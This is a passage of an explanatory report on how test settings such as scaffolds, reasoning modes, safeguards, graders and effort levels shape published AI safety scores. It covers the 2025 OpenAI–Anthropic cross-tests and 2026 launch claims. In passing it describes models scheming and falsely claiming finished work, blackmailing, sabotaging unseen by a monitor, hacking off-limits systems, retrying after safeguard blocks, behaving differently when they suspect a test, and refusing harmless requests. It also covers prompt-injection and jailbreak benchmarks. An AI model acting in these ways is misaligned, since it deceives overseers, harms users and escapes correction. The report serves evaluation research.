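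The critic's small pooled effect also masks large changes. On bias questions, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained the answer and rose from 96.8% to 98.6% when it didn't. The critic seems to have pushed models towards answering "cannot be determined" whether or not that was correct, much as a strict system prompt pushes a model towards refusing.

In a further experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only the review instructions. A chain of calls with neutral instructions changed each model's accuracy on bias questions by less than 4 points. Instructions to look aggressively for bias lowered accuracy for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mistral Large 2. The wording of an agent's instructions can therefore affect accuracy more than the number of steps does.

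### How map-reduce loses the answer options

In an invented example in the style of the bias benchmark, an older man and a younger man are waiting in a bank, and the question is which of them needed help with the banking app. The options are (A) the older man, (B) the younger man and (C) not enough information, which is the right answer.

The first call receives the whole question and breaks it into smaller ones, such as "Which age groups have trouble with banking apps?" Each of these goes to a separate worker call, which receives only its own sub-question. Because the worker isn't given the answer options, which include "not enough information", it answers that older people have more trouble. The final call receives the original question and its options, along with the workers' answers, which now point to A.

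Gringras recorded 150 map-reduce runs to check how often this happened. Half of the original questions had visible option markers, but such markers appeared in none of the first worker's 150 inputs, 3 of the second worker's 148 and 5 of the third worker's 125.

This is partly an artefact of measurement. The test penalises map-reduce for losing the answer options, but people rarely give agents multiple-choice questions, and tasks such as summarising contracts have no answer options. To estimate the effect of losing them, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt and reran 200 questions on bias and misconceptions with five models.

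| Model | Safe, direct API | Safe, map-reduce | Safe, map-reduce with options | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The missing options probably explain most of Opus's loss, though not GPT-5.2's. The workers' new prompts also included an instruction to consider the options, which may explain some of the recovery. Some of the remaining loss could be real. In the bank example, the worker lost the passage as well as the options, and a real agent that splits up a sensitive request could lose context in the same way.

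How a developer builds the scaffold also affects the results. On 50 bias questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's map-reduce lowered accuracy by 28 points. A version built in LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, let its workers see the original question and lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

### The format of the question

Removing the answer options turns a multiple-choice question into an open-ended one, so Gringras also compared the two formats directly, using 220 questions and five models. Open-ended answers scored 4.8 points higher on bias, 5.7 higher on misconceptions and 19.6 higher on sycophancy, but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Changing the format often affected scores more than changing the scaffold did.

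Changing the question format also reversed a ranking. GPT-5.2 gave a higher share of non-sycophantic answers than Opus 4.6 in multiple-choice form (57.1% against 42.1%) but a lower share in open form (60.0% against 75.0%). The scoring may explain part of the reversal, because a fixed rule marked the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open ones. Whatever the cause, either company could truthfully claim to have the less sycophantic model by reporting only the format in which its model led.

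### How far to trust one overall score

Gringras also estimated whether the models' overall scores would hold up with other benchmarks and scaffolds, using a statistic from educational testing called the generalizability coefficient:

*G* = lasting differences between models ÷ (lasting differences between models + differences due to the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds)

Both quantities are variances. A *G* of 1 would mean that the models' relative scores stay the same whichever benchmarks and scaffolds a tester picks, and a *G* of 0 that the overall score reflects no lasting difference between models. The estimate is 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, so the data are consistent with an overall score that is anywhere from nearly useless to quite good.

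The interval is this wide because the estimate comes from only five models and four benchmarks. The estimate was zero before Gringras discarded the faulty records, and it rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy questions. Gringras projects that *G* would be only 0.51 even with 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds. These results are a good reason to compare models one benchmark at a time, but they don't prove that an overall ranking is impossible.

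The study provides less evidence about agents that act in the world. Its ReAct agent had a calculator, a notepad and a way to search the prompt, but no web access or files to delete. All four benchmarks consist of questions, and none gives the model a chance to exceed its permissions or follow instructions hidden in a web page. The small effect of ReAct is therefore not a reason to feel reassured about a coding agent.

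Another limitation Gringras discloses is that Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, did most of the work of building the test software. When Opus's results are excluded, map-reduce still lowers the pooled score by 5.6 points, but the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant. Excluding those results doesn't remove Opus's influence on the software, such as prompts or answer-reading rules that happen to suit it, and Gringras says someone else needs to repeat the work with software built another way.

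Small choices of this kind can have large effects. Llama 4 often reasons at length before it answers, and scoring the last answer in each response instead of the first raised its measured accuracy on one set of bias questions from 76.7% to 93.0%.

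## What settings did OpenAI and Anthropic use when they tested each other's models in 2025?

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results on the same day in August. The models are old now, but both companies described their settings in unusual detail and often said where a setting distorted a result. Bowman and colleagues wrote Anthropic's report. OpenAI's report has the same main title and the subtitle *OpenAI Safety Tests*.

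Neither company set out to rank the models. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic say they are "not prioritizing precise quantitative comparisons between our models and OpenAI's". OpenAI writes, "We're not aiming for exact, apples-to-apples comparisons with each other's systems". Both explain that they knew their own models better and had better access to them. Both companies still often say in their reports that one model did better than another, and the settings behind those statements differed a lot.

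| Setting | Anthropic's report | OpenAI's report |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | The same six |
| Access | Public developer API | Public API for the Claude models |
| External filters | OpenAI relaxed some | Anthropic relaxed some |
| System prompts | An AI auditor wrote them to suit each scenario | Each test had its own; OpenAI left out its separate "developer" messages in several tests |
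| Reasoning | Off for Claude in the main audit; o3 and o4-mini always reason | On for Claude in most tests, with some extra runs without it |
| Tools | A text-only format built for Claude in the main audit; the APIs' own tool support in a sabotage test | Off in the factual tests; format not stated for the agent tests |
| Judge | Claude Opus 4 in the main audit, Claude Sonnet 4 in a second one | Automatic graders, plus manual review |
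| Sample size | Main audit: about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Second audit: 50 runs per model | Main jailbreak test: 60 questions in about 20 variations each. Scheming tests: 13 tasks, 100 runs each |

Technical limits also affected what the companies could test. Anthropic left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it wasn't compatible with the API that Anthropic's tools best supported. Anthropic also had to drop any test that required reading a model's private reasoning. OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning, and its report quotes Opus 4's reasoning at length.

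### Claude with and without reasoning

Anthropic describes Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 as "hybrid reasoning" models, which can reason before answering or answer directly. Most of OpenAI's tests therefore used a different configuration of Claude Opus 4 from the one in Anthropic's main audit.

In that audit, a helpful-only version of Opus 4 played the user, made up the simulated environment and steered each model through a long conversation. Bowman and colleagues found that o3 was often comparable to or better than Anthropic's best public models. But o3 reasoned on every turn and the Claude models didn't reason at all, so the audit can't show how o3 would compare with Claude models with reasoning turned on.

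OpenAI treats o3's strong results in Anthropic's tests as support for its view that reasoning makes models safer. But in the same tests, Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3 when users asked for help with something harmful, even with reasoning off. o3 was more cautious than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't reason, but it also differs from them in other ways, so reasoning may not explain the gap.

Models with reasoning off also did better in two of OpenAI's own tests. In one, OpenAI told each model to act as a maths tutor who guides the student without giving away the answer, then tried to talk it into revealing the answer. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off beat Opus 4 with reasoning on "by a wide margin", though the text gives no score for either. Because the models differ as well as the reasoning settings, Sonnet might simply be the better tutor. But OpenAI's summary also makes the broader claim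 that Claude did better in this test without reasoning. The report counts seven models in the test when there were only six, so OpenAI presumably tested at least one Claude model both with and without reasoning.

The other test looked for scheming, which here means taking an action the model shouldn't take or lying about it afterwards. In one of the 13 tasks, an agent gets an impossible programming job and may falsely claim to have finished it. OpenAI measured how often each model schemed in each task, then averaged the 13 rates. Opus 4 schemed more often on average with reasoning on than off. Because only the setting changed, this is better evidence about reasoning than the tutor result.

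The average can still mislead because it doesn't show how scheming is spread across tasks. A model averages 7.7% if it schemes in every run of one task and never in the other 12, or if it schemes in one run out of 13 on every task. Opus 4's worse result with reasoning on could therefore come from one or two tasks. OpenAI recognises this problem and also counts the tasks in which each model schemed never, in under 5% of runs or in under half. It found no consistent advantage for models with or without reasoning, since o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least while o4-mini did about as badly as Opus 4 with reasoning on.

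When reasoning is on, testers can also read it for signs that a model suspects a test. Opus 4 and o3 sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be one, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret. A model with reasoning off might respond to the same cues without writing anything about them.

### The same instruction in a different kind of message

The tutor test also shows how hard it is to give two companies' models the same instructions. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source, with system messages first, then developer messages, user messages and tool output. Claude has no separate developer message, so OpenAI based its main tutor results on system messages alone to make the comparison more direct.

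Leaving out the developer message put GPT-4.1 at a disadvantage. When OpenAI included it, GPT-4.1's score rose to above 0.75, and o3 scored above 0.98. A company building a tutoring product on GPT-4.1 could use that message, and OpenAI's own example of how the ranking works is a maths tutor that gets its instructions from a developer message. Omitting it made the test more uniform but less like how people would use the model. The gain is a little odd, because system messages already rank highest. OpenAI doesn't explain it, but the models may have had more training on developer messages of this kind.

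A low tutor score is also hard to interpret. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenAI, warn that testers can confuse a failure to rank instructions correctly with a failure to follow instructions at all. A model that gives the student the answer may have put the student's request above the system message, or it may be bad at following rules. The first problem would worry a developer who relies on system messages for safety, while the second is closer to a lack of skill.

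In Anthropic's audit, the auditor wrote the system prompts, some of which encouraged the model to help with harmful requests. Bowman and colleagues sent these prompts as system messages, but understood that some newer OpenAI models receive such messages labeled as coming from a developer rather than OpenAI. Claude makes no such distinction. Some OpenAI models may therefore have given the same text less authority than Claude did, which should have made harmful system prompts easier for them to resist.

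### Tools that suited Claude

When an agent uses a tool, the software around it has to recognise the request, run the tool and return the result. The OpenAI and Anthropic APIs both have a dedicated mechanism for this. Anthropic's main audit instead put the tool requests and results in the text of the conversation, marked with special tags that the system prompt explained. Anthropic had built and optimised this setup for Claude.

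GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool errors in about 6% of all transcripts, and in a somewhat larger share of those where they tried to use a tool. Most often, the model wrote that it was using a tool but ended its turn without calling it. Bowman and colleagues say their set-up almost certainly caused these errors. They don't think the errors substantially change their findings on misuse, sycophancy or strange behaviour. That seems reasonable, since a model can give dangerous advice or flatter a user without tools.

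They don't say the same about whistleblowing, where a model leaks evidence of wrongdoing to outsiders without being told to. In their main example, GPT-4.1 emailed reporters using a command-line tool. Opus 4 seemed to whistleblow most often, by a modest margin. Part of that margin may come from the scaffold, because a model that tries to send such an email but gets the format wrong could seem less prone to whistleblowing than it is.

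Anthropic's setup for another test, SHADE-Arena, had a similar problem. The test gives an agent an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and measures whether the agent can complete the side task without a monitoring model detecting it. This time Anthropic used the APIs' own tool support, but its software still didn't carry the models' hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, which could particularly hurt the performance of o3 and o4-mini.

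The Claude models succeeded at sabotage much more often than OpenAI's, so their raw scores make them look more dangerous. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of that gap to how well each model could work in their set-up. To adjust for this, they compare each model's success on the harmful task with its success on the ordinary one. Suppose one model completes 40% of ordinary tasks and 10% of harmful ones, while another completes 20% and 5%. The first commits twice as much sabotage, but both have a ratio of 0.25, so neither is better at sabotage relative to its general ability. After adjustment, o3 did worse at sabotage than expected and o4-mini did better. The adjustment is only approximate, because losing its earlier reasoning might hurt a model more when it has to hide something.

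Poor performance can also look like safety in jailbreak tests. OpenAI found that the Claude models resisted some attacks apparently because they hadn't understood the request.

OpenAI turned tools off for its factual tests. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered far more often and made more false statements. On a set of short factual questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was roughly the same for o3 and the two Claude models, so they differed mainly in how often they guessed. OpenAI adds that the questions become almost trivial when current models can browse the web. The companies' models do differ, but this result applies to products without search.

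### Tests built around one company's models

Both companies had designed some of their tests to expose weaknesses in their own models. Anthropic wrote its blackmail scenario with Claude's known problems in mind. o3 and o4-mini couldn't be tested on it as written, so Anthropic modified the environment for them. In the modified version, o3 blackmailed someone in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. Bowman and colleagues warn that these rates aren't directly comparable with those of the other models.

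Even the direction of the difference is uncertain, because a model that doesn't blackmail anyone may misbehave in other ways. For example, o3 sometimes made up claims that served its own interests, which a blackmail rate doesn't count. Bowman and colleagues recommend treating the results as proof that all the models will behave this way under some prompts, not as a measure of which is worst.

OpenAI's scheming tasks came mostly from attempts to catch its own smaller reasoning models, which may partly explain o4-mini's poor result. Its test of conflicts between system messages and users also began with its own models. People looked for conversations that made particular OpenAI models break their instructions, and OpenAI then replayed them to the other models. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did slightly better than o3 on this test, which OpenAI says is to be expected because Claude may have weaknesses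 that nobody had searched for.

A company's tests can be hardest on its own models while its software gives those models an advantage. These two biases may not cancel out.

### When the grader makes the gap

OpenAI's main jailbreak test used a version of the StrongREJECT benchmark. Each model faced 60 questions in about 20 variations each, or roughly 1,200 attempts. An automatic grader gave each answer a "badness" score from 0 to 1. OpenAI reported Goodness@0.1, the average of 1 minus badness over the most harmful 10% of attempts.

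o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. After checking many of the failures by hand, OpenAI concluded that most of this gap came from grader errors, which affected every model but were more common for Claude. In one example, a landlord wanted help hiding the fact that he discriminated against tenants. Sonnet 4 bluntly refused, and the grader marked the answer as safe. Opus 4 listed lawful screening criteria that apply equally to everyone, and the grader marked it as a failure. Neither answer helped him discriminate.

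A measure based only on the worst answers gives such errors more weight. Suppose a model gives 1,200 safe answers and the grader wrongly gives 12 of them the maximum badness score. The model's average score over all the answers would be 0.99. But the 12 errors would all be among the 120 answers that Goodness@0.1 counts, so its Goodness@0.1 score would be 0.90, a loss of ten times as many points.

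The metric also matters when comparing reports. OpenAI's system card reports StrongREJECT scores of 0.97 for o3 and 0.96 for o4-mini, but those figures are the share of answers that were not unsafe. Comparing them with a Goodness@0.1 score for Claude would make Claude look worse even if all three models had answered equally well.

Some of the gap was real, as the manual review found one kind of jailbreak that o3 resisted noticeably better than the Claude models did. But OpenAI overstates its detailed results when it says in its summary that Claude did worse than o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaking, because most of the gap on StrongREJECT was spurious and Sonnet 4 was one of the two best performers on the tutor test.

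### Findings that hold up in both reports

The most solid finding is that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied with harmful requests more readily than the Claude models or o3. Anthropic tested this in long conversations, with Claude's reasoning off and a Claude model as judge. OpenAI used a fixed set of jailbreaks, with Claude's reasoning on and a different grader. A Claude judge might favour Claude's answers, but OpenAI's grader made more mistakes with the Claude models, and both labs still reached the same result. OpenAI also says the weakness of the two GPT models remained extremely clear after allowing for grader errors.

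As Bowman and colleagues acknowledge, the finding may not hold for the products, whose full safeguards they didn't test.

The ranking of o3 against the Claude models is much less certain. Anthropic's second audit used Sonnet 4 as the auditor and encouraged many short conversations instead of a few long ones. In that audit, o3 was no better than the Claude models on misuse. The position of o4-mini is unclear even within Anthropic's report. The opening summary describes it as at least as well aligned as Claude overall, but the section on the main audit lists it among the worse models.

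It's also unclear which company's models are more cautious. In Anthropic's main audit, o3 clearly refused without good reason in about 4% of transcripts, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4, but in OpenAI's factual tests, the Claude models declined to answer far more often.

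## Which settings lie behind the safety claims made at model launches?

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, has six rows of alignment results, and only one includes another company's models. All three are Anthropic's, so the post has no evidence that Astra is better aligned than models from Google, Meta or xAI.

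The table lists this claim alongside four others, from xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.5 (which Willison quotes), and Anthropic's system cards for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5.

| Launch | Claim | Test behind it | Compared with | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | "overall presents a low risk for malicious use and loss of control" | Several, including requests for help with serious crimes | Nobody | The system with xAI's mitigations |
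| Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | "harder to trick with prompt injection than any other frontier model in the industry" | Attack success after a set number of attempts | Other companies' leading models | The model; Anthropic's browser product adds classifiers |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | "the lowest—that is, best—result yet seen on an external benchmark" | Prompt injection, by the testing company Gray Swan | Earlier results on that benchmark | Mythos 5, extended to Fable 5 |
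| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | "our most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit" | Anthropic's own audit | Three Anthropic models | The model's own conduct |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" | OpenAI's own computer-use test | Three Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol | The model without some of OpenAI's usual protections |

Only the claims for Opus 4.5 and Astra cover the whole industry. According to thezvi, Anthropic also called Opus 4.5 the most aligned frontier model to date, though "with many subtleties". xAI judged the risk from its deployed system to be low with mitigations in place, while OpenAI based its claim on a test with protections removed. Comparing "low risk" with "most aligned" therefore doesn't help anyone decide which of the two products is safer.

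Customers can run Grok 4.20, a later xAI model, as a single agent or as several agents working together. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the tests used single-agent mode unless stated otherwise, so most of the card's safety figures apply only to that mode. This disclosure is useful because Gringras's results show that a scaffold can change a safety score.

### The test behind "most aligned"

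In its cross-company test, OpenAI gives an agent browsing and office tasks chosen to tempt it into mistakes, such as making a purchase nobody approved. The score is the share of unwanted outcomes. OpenAI ran all the models in the same simple agent software, based on tools available in both its own API and Anthropic's.

It also left out two protections that its customers normally get. One is Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky commands and can block them. The other is a confirmation policy, which instructs the model when to stop and ask the user. OpenAI's system card gives results with and without the confirmation policy for what appears to be the same test in different software.

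| Unwanted outcomes | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch post, neither protection | 2.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% | 11.5% | 18.3% |
| Launch post, with Auto-review | 1.8% | 4.3% | – | – | – |
| System card, no confirmation policy | 3.4% | 18.8% | – | – | – |
| System card, with confirmation policy | 3.0% | 8.0% | – | – | – |

The first row is a reasonable comparison, and better than most that a developer could make of its own product. Astra's rate is about a quarter of Fable 5.1's. But OpenAI wrote the tasks, and the post doesn't state how many there were or what effort level each Claude model used. According to a footnote, "provider-side safeguards" still differed, so Anthropic's filters may have affected the Claude scores.

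Sol scored 22.0% in the launch post's software and 18.8% in the system card's, while Astra scored 2.4% and 3.4%. Sol's rate is therefore about nine times Astra's in the launch post and five and a half times in the system card. OpenAI says the set-up in Codex, its coding tool, is more complex and can produce different error rates. Shifts of one to three points wouldn't erase the seven-point gap between Astra and Fable 5.1, but they could reverse the order of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, which are two points apart.

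Auto-review cut Sol's rate by about four-fifths, to 4.3%. That is less than half of Fable 5.1's 9.5%, so comparing the two figures would make Sol look safer. When both models were tested without the added protections, Sol's rate was more than twice Fable 5.1's. OpenAI avoided this misleading comparison by leaving the Claude cells blank for the results with Auto-review on.

Because of the blanks, readers also can't tell from the post which company's product is safer. A week later, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, a post for business customers, repeated the "most aligned" claim and described the model as available in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API. Codex and ChatGPT Work normally include the protections that the test left out, and Anthropic's products have protections of their own. Neither post compares the two sets of protections.

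### Safeguards on for one figure and off for the next

The configuration changes from test to test in the Astra system card. OpenAI usually states the change in the text around a figure, but a reader who takes only the figure will miss it.

| Test | Configuration | Astra against Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests | External safeguards off | Level or better |
| Users under 18 | Protections for minors on | Better in all six categories |
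| Jailbreaks | External safeguards off | More robust |
| Gray Swan prompt injection | Safeguards on for Astra | 8.5% against 27.0% within 15 attempts |
| Attacks on off-limits systems during hacking tasks | Cyber safeguards off, maximum effort | 0% against 55.4% |
| False statements about coding work | Standard developer prompt removed, maximum effort | Sol about four times as high |
| Simulated coding work inside OpenAI | Codex software and system prompt | Serious flags on 0.063% of tasks against 0.135% |

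OpenAI says it turns safeguards off to check that the model's underlying behaviour is good enough without them. This is sensible, but it makes some improvements look larger than customers would find them. For example, the fourfold difference comes from a test without the developer prompt that OpenAI includes in all its own products, which is meant to prevent false statements about coding work.

The confirmation policy is one example. Astra beat Sol by 15.4 percentage points without the policy but by 5.0 points with it, which is the default for users. The lead shrank because the policy prevented many of Sol's mistakes, while Astra had few left to prevent. Astra is still clearly better, but a customer who upgrades from Sol would gain about a third of the improvement measured without the policy.

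The simulated coding work is probably closest to real use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its own employees' Codex sessions and had each model produce the next turn, while another model simulated the tools' responses. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73, so serious problems were rare for both models, and Astra had about half as many. That is a much less dramatic difference than the 0% against 55.4% reported for the same two models. The two comparisons used different tasks as well as different safeguards, so the safeguards can't explain the whole difference between their results.

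OpenAI compares an 8.5% prompt-injection rate for Astra's "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" with 27.0% for Sol, but doesn't specify in the same passage whether Sol also had safeguards. If it didn't, some of the improvement would come from the safeguards rather than the new model.

### The best score at any effort

A note under the launch post's tables reads, "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." This appears to apply to every model in the tables, so there is no evidence that OpenAI ran Astra at its highest effort and left rival models at their defaults.

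Taking the best of several scores still tends to overstate a model's performance. Suppose a model is equally good at five effort levels, and chance moves each measured score by about 2 points (one standard deviation). The best of the five scores will be about 2.3 points too high on average. A rival tested at only one level doesn't get this increase. The note doesn't give the number of levels at which OpenAI ran each model. Also, no customer uses whichever level happened to do best on each test.

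The note is also ambiguous for safety tests, where a lower number is usually better, because "maximum" could mean the best result or the highest rate of bad behaviour. One of these tests gives an agent an extremely hard hacking exercise and plants an easier target on nearby systems that it isn't supposed to attack. The launch post reports that Sol attacked those systems 48.2% of the time, whereas the system card reports 55.4% at maximum effort. Unless the test changed between the two documents, 48.2% isn't Sol's highest rate. If it is Sol's lowest rate at any effort, OpenAI used the older model's best result.

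OpenAI also seems to have used the less flattering comparison for its test of how models react when Auto-review blocks them. In the launch table, Sol tried to get round the block in 0.29% of cases. In the system card, Sol attempted this in 5% of runs at maximum effort, mostly by retrying a similar command, and exploited gaps in the block in 0.3%. The launch figure apparently covers only the exploited gaps. Reporting the 5% would have made Astra's zero look more impressive, so this mismatch is a poor basis for accusing OpenAI of picking favourable numbers.

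The test software can matter as much as reasoning effort. The ARC Prize Foundation scored Astra twice on the same day on its ARC-AGI-3 capability benchmark. Astra got 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

### When the score belongs to another configuration

OpenAI's launch table lists Fable 5.1 at 30.4% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known software flaws into working exploits. According to a footnote, the score comes from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an industry analysis, criticises OpenAI for putting this in a footnote.

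The label is misleading, but the comparison is fair. OpenAI ran Astra without its production safeguards too, and using the filtered version of Claude would have made Astra's lead larger. Neither score reflects what the public can get. OpenAI states in the same post that the released Astra refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits.

OpenAI left Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry tests because they refuse most of the questions. On a health test, it had Opus 5 answer the questions that Fable 5.1 refused, and counted those answers in Fable 5.1's score of 58.1%. OpenAI discloses this substitution. The combined answers are roughly what a customer who has Opus 5 as a fallback would receive.

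Many of those refusals are probably intentional. In its post on redeploying Fable 5, Anthropic says it set the classifiers to trigger on some requests it knew were likely to be harmless, to give attackers less room to work. It made this safety margin much wider than at any earlier launch. OpenAI's capability table shows the effect of that choice only as a dash and a footnote.

Anthropic also uses results from one configuration to make claims about another. It tested Mythos 5 against attacks on agents and applied the results to Fable 5 "by extension". In the launch post, Anthropic reasons that Fable 5's alignment "will be similar" because the underlying model is the same.

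This inference is sound for ordinary work. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and that Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos in those sessions. The inference doesn't hold for misuse tests in biology or hacking, where far more than 5% of requests would trigger the classifiers.

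A system's safety also depends on what its safeguards do. According to the change log in a copy of Anthropic's card, the company removed a footnote about the alignment of models that used the original version of one safeguard. That version was the abandoned plan, described earlier, to degrade some answers. A safeguard that secretly gives worse answers could make a system less honest even though the model's weights are unchanged.

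### Two scores for the same rival

Among launch claims, those about prompt injection come closest to ranking companies directly. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces results from the indirect prompt injection (IPI) benchmark. The score is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Opus 5 scored 2.0%, ahead of Mythos 5 at 2.6% and Opus 4.8 at 5.5%. The best model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark at 16.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0%.

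OpenAI's system card has results from a Gray Swan benchmark with the same name and the same number of attempts (15), but Sol's result there is 27.0%. OpenAI describes its version as 1,810 selected attacks from contests held in early 2026. The two tests may have used different attacks, safeguards or versions of Sol. Because the results for Sol differ, Astra's 8.5% from OpenAI's card doesn't belong in a table beside Opus 5's 2.0%.

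Sol's scores on both tests allow a rough conversion between them. Multiplying Astra's 8.5% by 20/27 gives about 6.3%, still three times Opus 5's rate. This assumes that whatever raised Sol's score would raise Astra's in the same proportion, which the interactions described in earlier sections make doubtful. Even so, the available figures suggest that the company claiming the "most aligned" model was behind on prompt injection. Both companies could be right, because one test measures resistance to an outside attacker and the other mostly measures care in ordinary work.

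A lead over rivals also doesn't mean a model is safe. Willison put Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.5 under the heading "Still susceptible to prompt injection". The later Opus 5 had the best IPI score, yet an automated attacker still got through in some of the coding scenarios described earlier. Human attackers may do better. Anthropic reports in a post on browser agents that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks.

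The same post describes classifiers that Anthropic uses with Claude for Chrome, its browser product, to detect hidden instructions and adjust Claude's behaviour. A result for the model alone would not reflect the classifiers' effect.

### Better than the previous model

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day Astra launched, calls the model "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and compares it only with Sol and other OpenAI models. OpenAI's launch post calls Astra both "our most aligned model" and "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", and readers could easily take the long list of improvements over Sol as support for the second claim. Anthropic is more careful about Opus 5, naming the audit and the three Claude models that Opus 5 beat.

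Such comparisons can favour the new model even when they are used to show progress within one company. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreaks by having attacker models try to break earlier GPT models, and it acknowledges that it therefore expects lower scores for GPT-5.5 and Sol. It built its set of difficult requests around cases its existing models weren't handling well.

Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 10% of all prompts, but their failures are unrelated. If a developer builds a test from the old model's failures, the old model will fail every prompt and the new one only a tenth, though neither is safer overall. The real bias will be smaller, because OpenAI's models share many weaknesses and the attacks targeted several models. OpenAI took half of its jailbreaks from an attacker it hadn't used in training, which checks whether Astra had merely learned to resist familiar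 attacks but doesn't remove the bias against the older models.

OpenAI designed the hacking test with the off-limits target after an incident in which, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, one of its models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A company should test for a failure that has already happened, but a new model can pass that test and fail in some other way. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on similar purpose-built traps, although its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in general. Six days after launch, OpenAI added a warning to the card that finding no failures doesn't establish that Astra will be reliable elsewhere. The card also includes AISI's finding that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in a simulation.

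Astra may also have behaved well partly because it suspected it was being tested. Apollo Research found that Astra voiced this suspicion in 41.1% of samples at "xhigh" effort and 50.6% at maximum, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at xhigh. Given those rates and only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. The system card includes this conclusion, but the launch post omits it.

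Two experiments suggest how much a model's awareness of being tested affects safety results. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing that model's internal signs of recognising a test modestly increased its cooperation with misuse. In the simulated Codex work, OpenAI excluded tasks where either Astra or Sol had voiced suspicion of a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Awareness is therefore less likely to explain Astra's lead, although a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

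### Why the settings don't match

Developers have less control over a rival's system than over their own. OpenAI can remove Auto-review from its own set-up, but it can't switch off filters that Anthropic runs on its servers. Outside evaluators can also have limited access. Apollo compared Astra's awareness of tests with GPT-5.5's rather than Sol's because it had no access to Sol's reasoning.

The number of configurations is another obstacle. Testing one model with safeguards on and off, with and without a system prompt, and at five effort levels takes 20 runs of every test. Six models take 120 runs, not counting repeats to measure random variation.

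Systems and scores also change after launch. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at their launches. On 22 September it corrected Astra's health scores because it had misconfigured the original test. The system card now has 64.7 on the professional version of the test, while the launch post has 63.4. OpenAI's card includes a dated log of such changes. The index page of Google DeepMind's *Model cards* has a single "published or updated" date for each card, 13 October 2026 for Gemini 4 Argon, so anyone who quotes a score should record when they read it.

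Developers can still describe the settings they used. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 is the best example among these launches, because it reports some results with and without the consumer system prompt, and others with reasoning and injection probes on and off. OpenAI's paired results for the confirmation policy are nearly as useful. By contrast, thezvi complained that Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro gave only a brief overview and mentioned several tests without giving their results.

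Where a developer discloses these settings also matters. The phrase "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" is in the first sentence of OpenAI's post, but the disclosure that Anthropic's safeguards differed from OpenAI's is in the sixteenth of 17 footnotes. Engadget put the claim in its headline, attributed to OpenAI.

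## Which settings do independent evaluators and leaderboards choose?

Independent evaluators test different configurations. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, leaves each developer's safeguards on. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, has compared American models that had external safeguards with Chinese models tested as bare weights, without such safeguards. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, runs a public tracker, but press coverage of it doesn't mention whether safeguards were on.

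The table draws on *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) for FAR.AI, the news site iAfrica for Gray Swan, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Setting | FAR.AI | Gray Swan, as reported | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Each developer's API, as plain chat | Not given | API for US models; CAISI's own servers for Chinese models |
| External safeguards | On | Not given | On for US models; the downloaded weights include none |
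| System prompt | Some attacks supply one; no default named | Not given | The developer's recommended prompt for GLM-5.2 |
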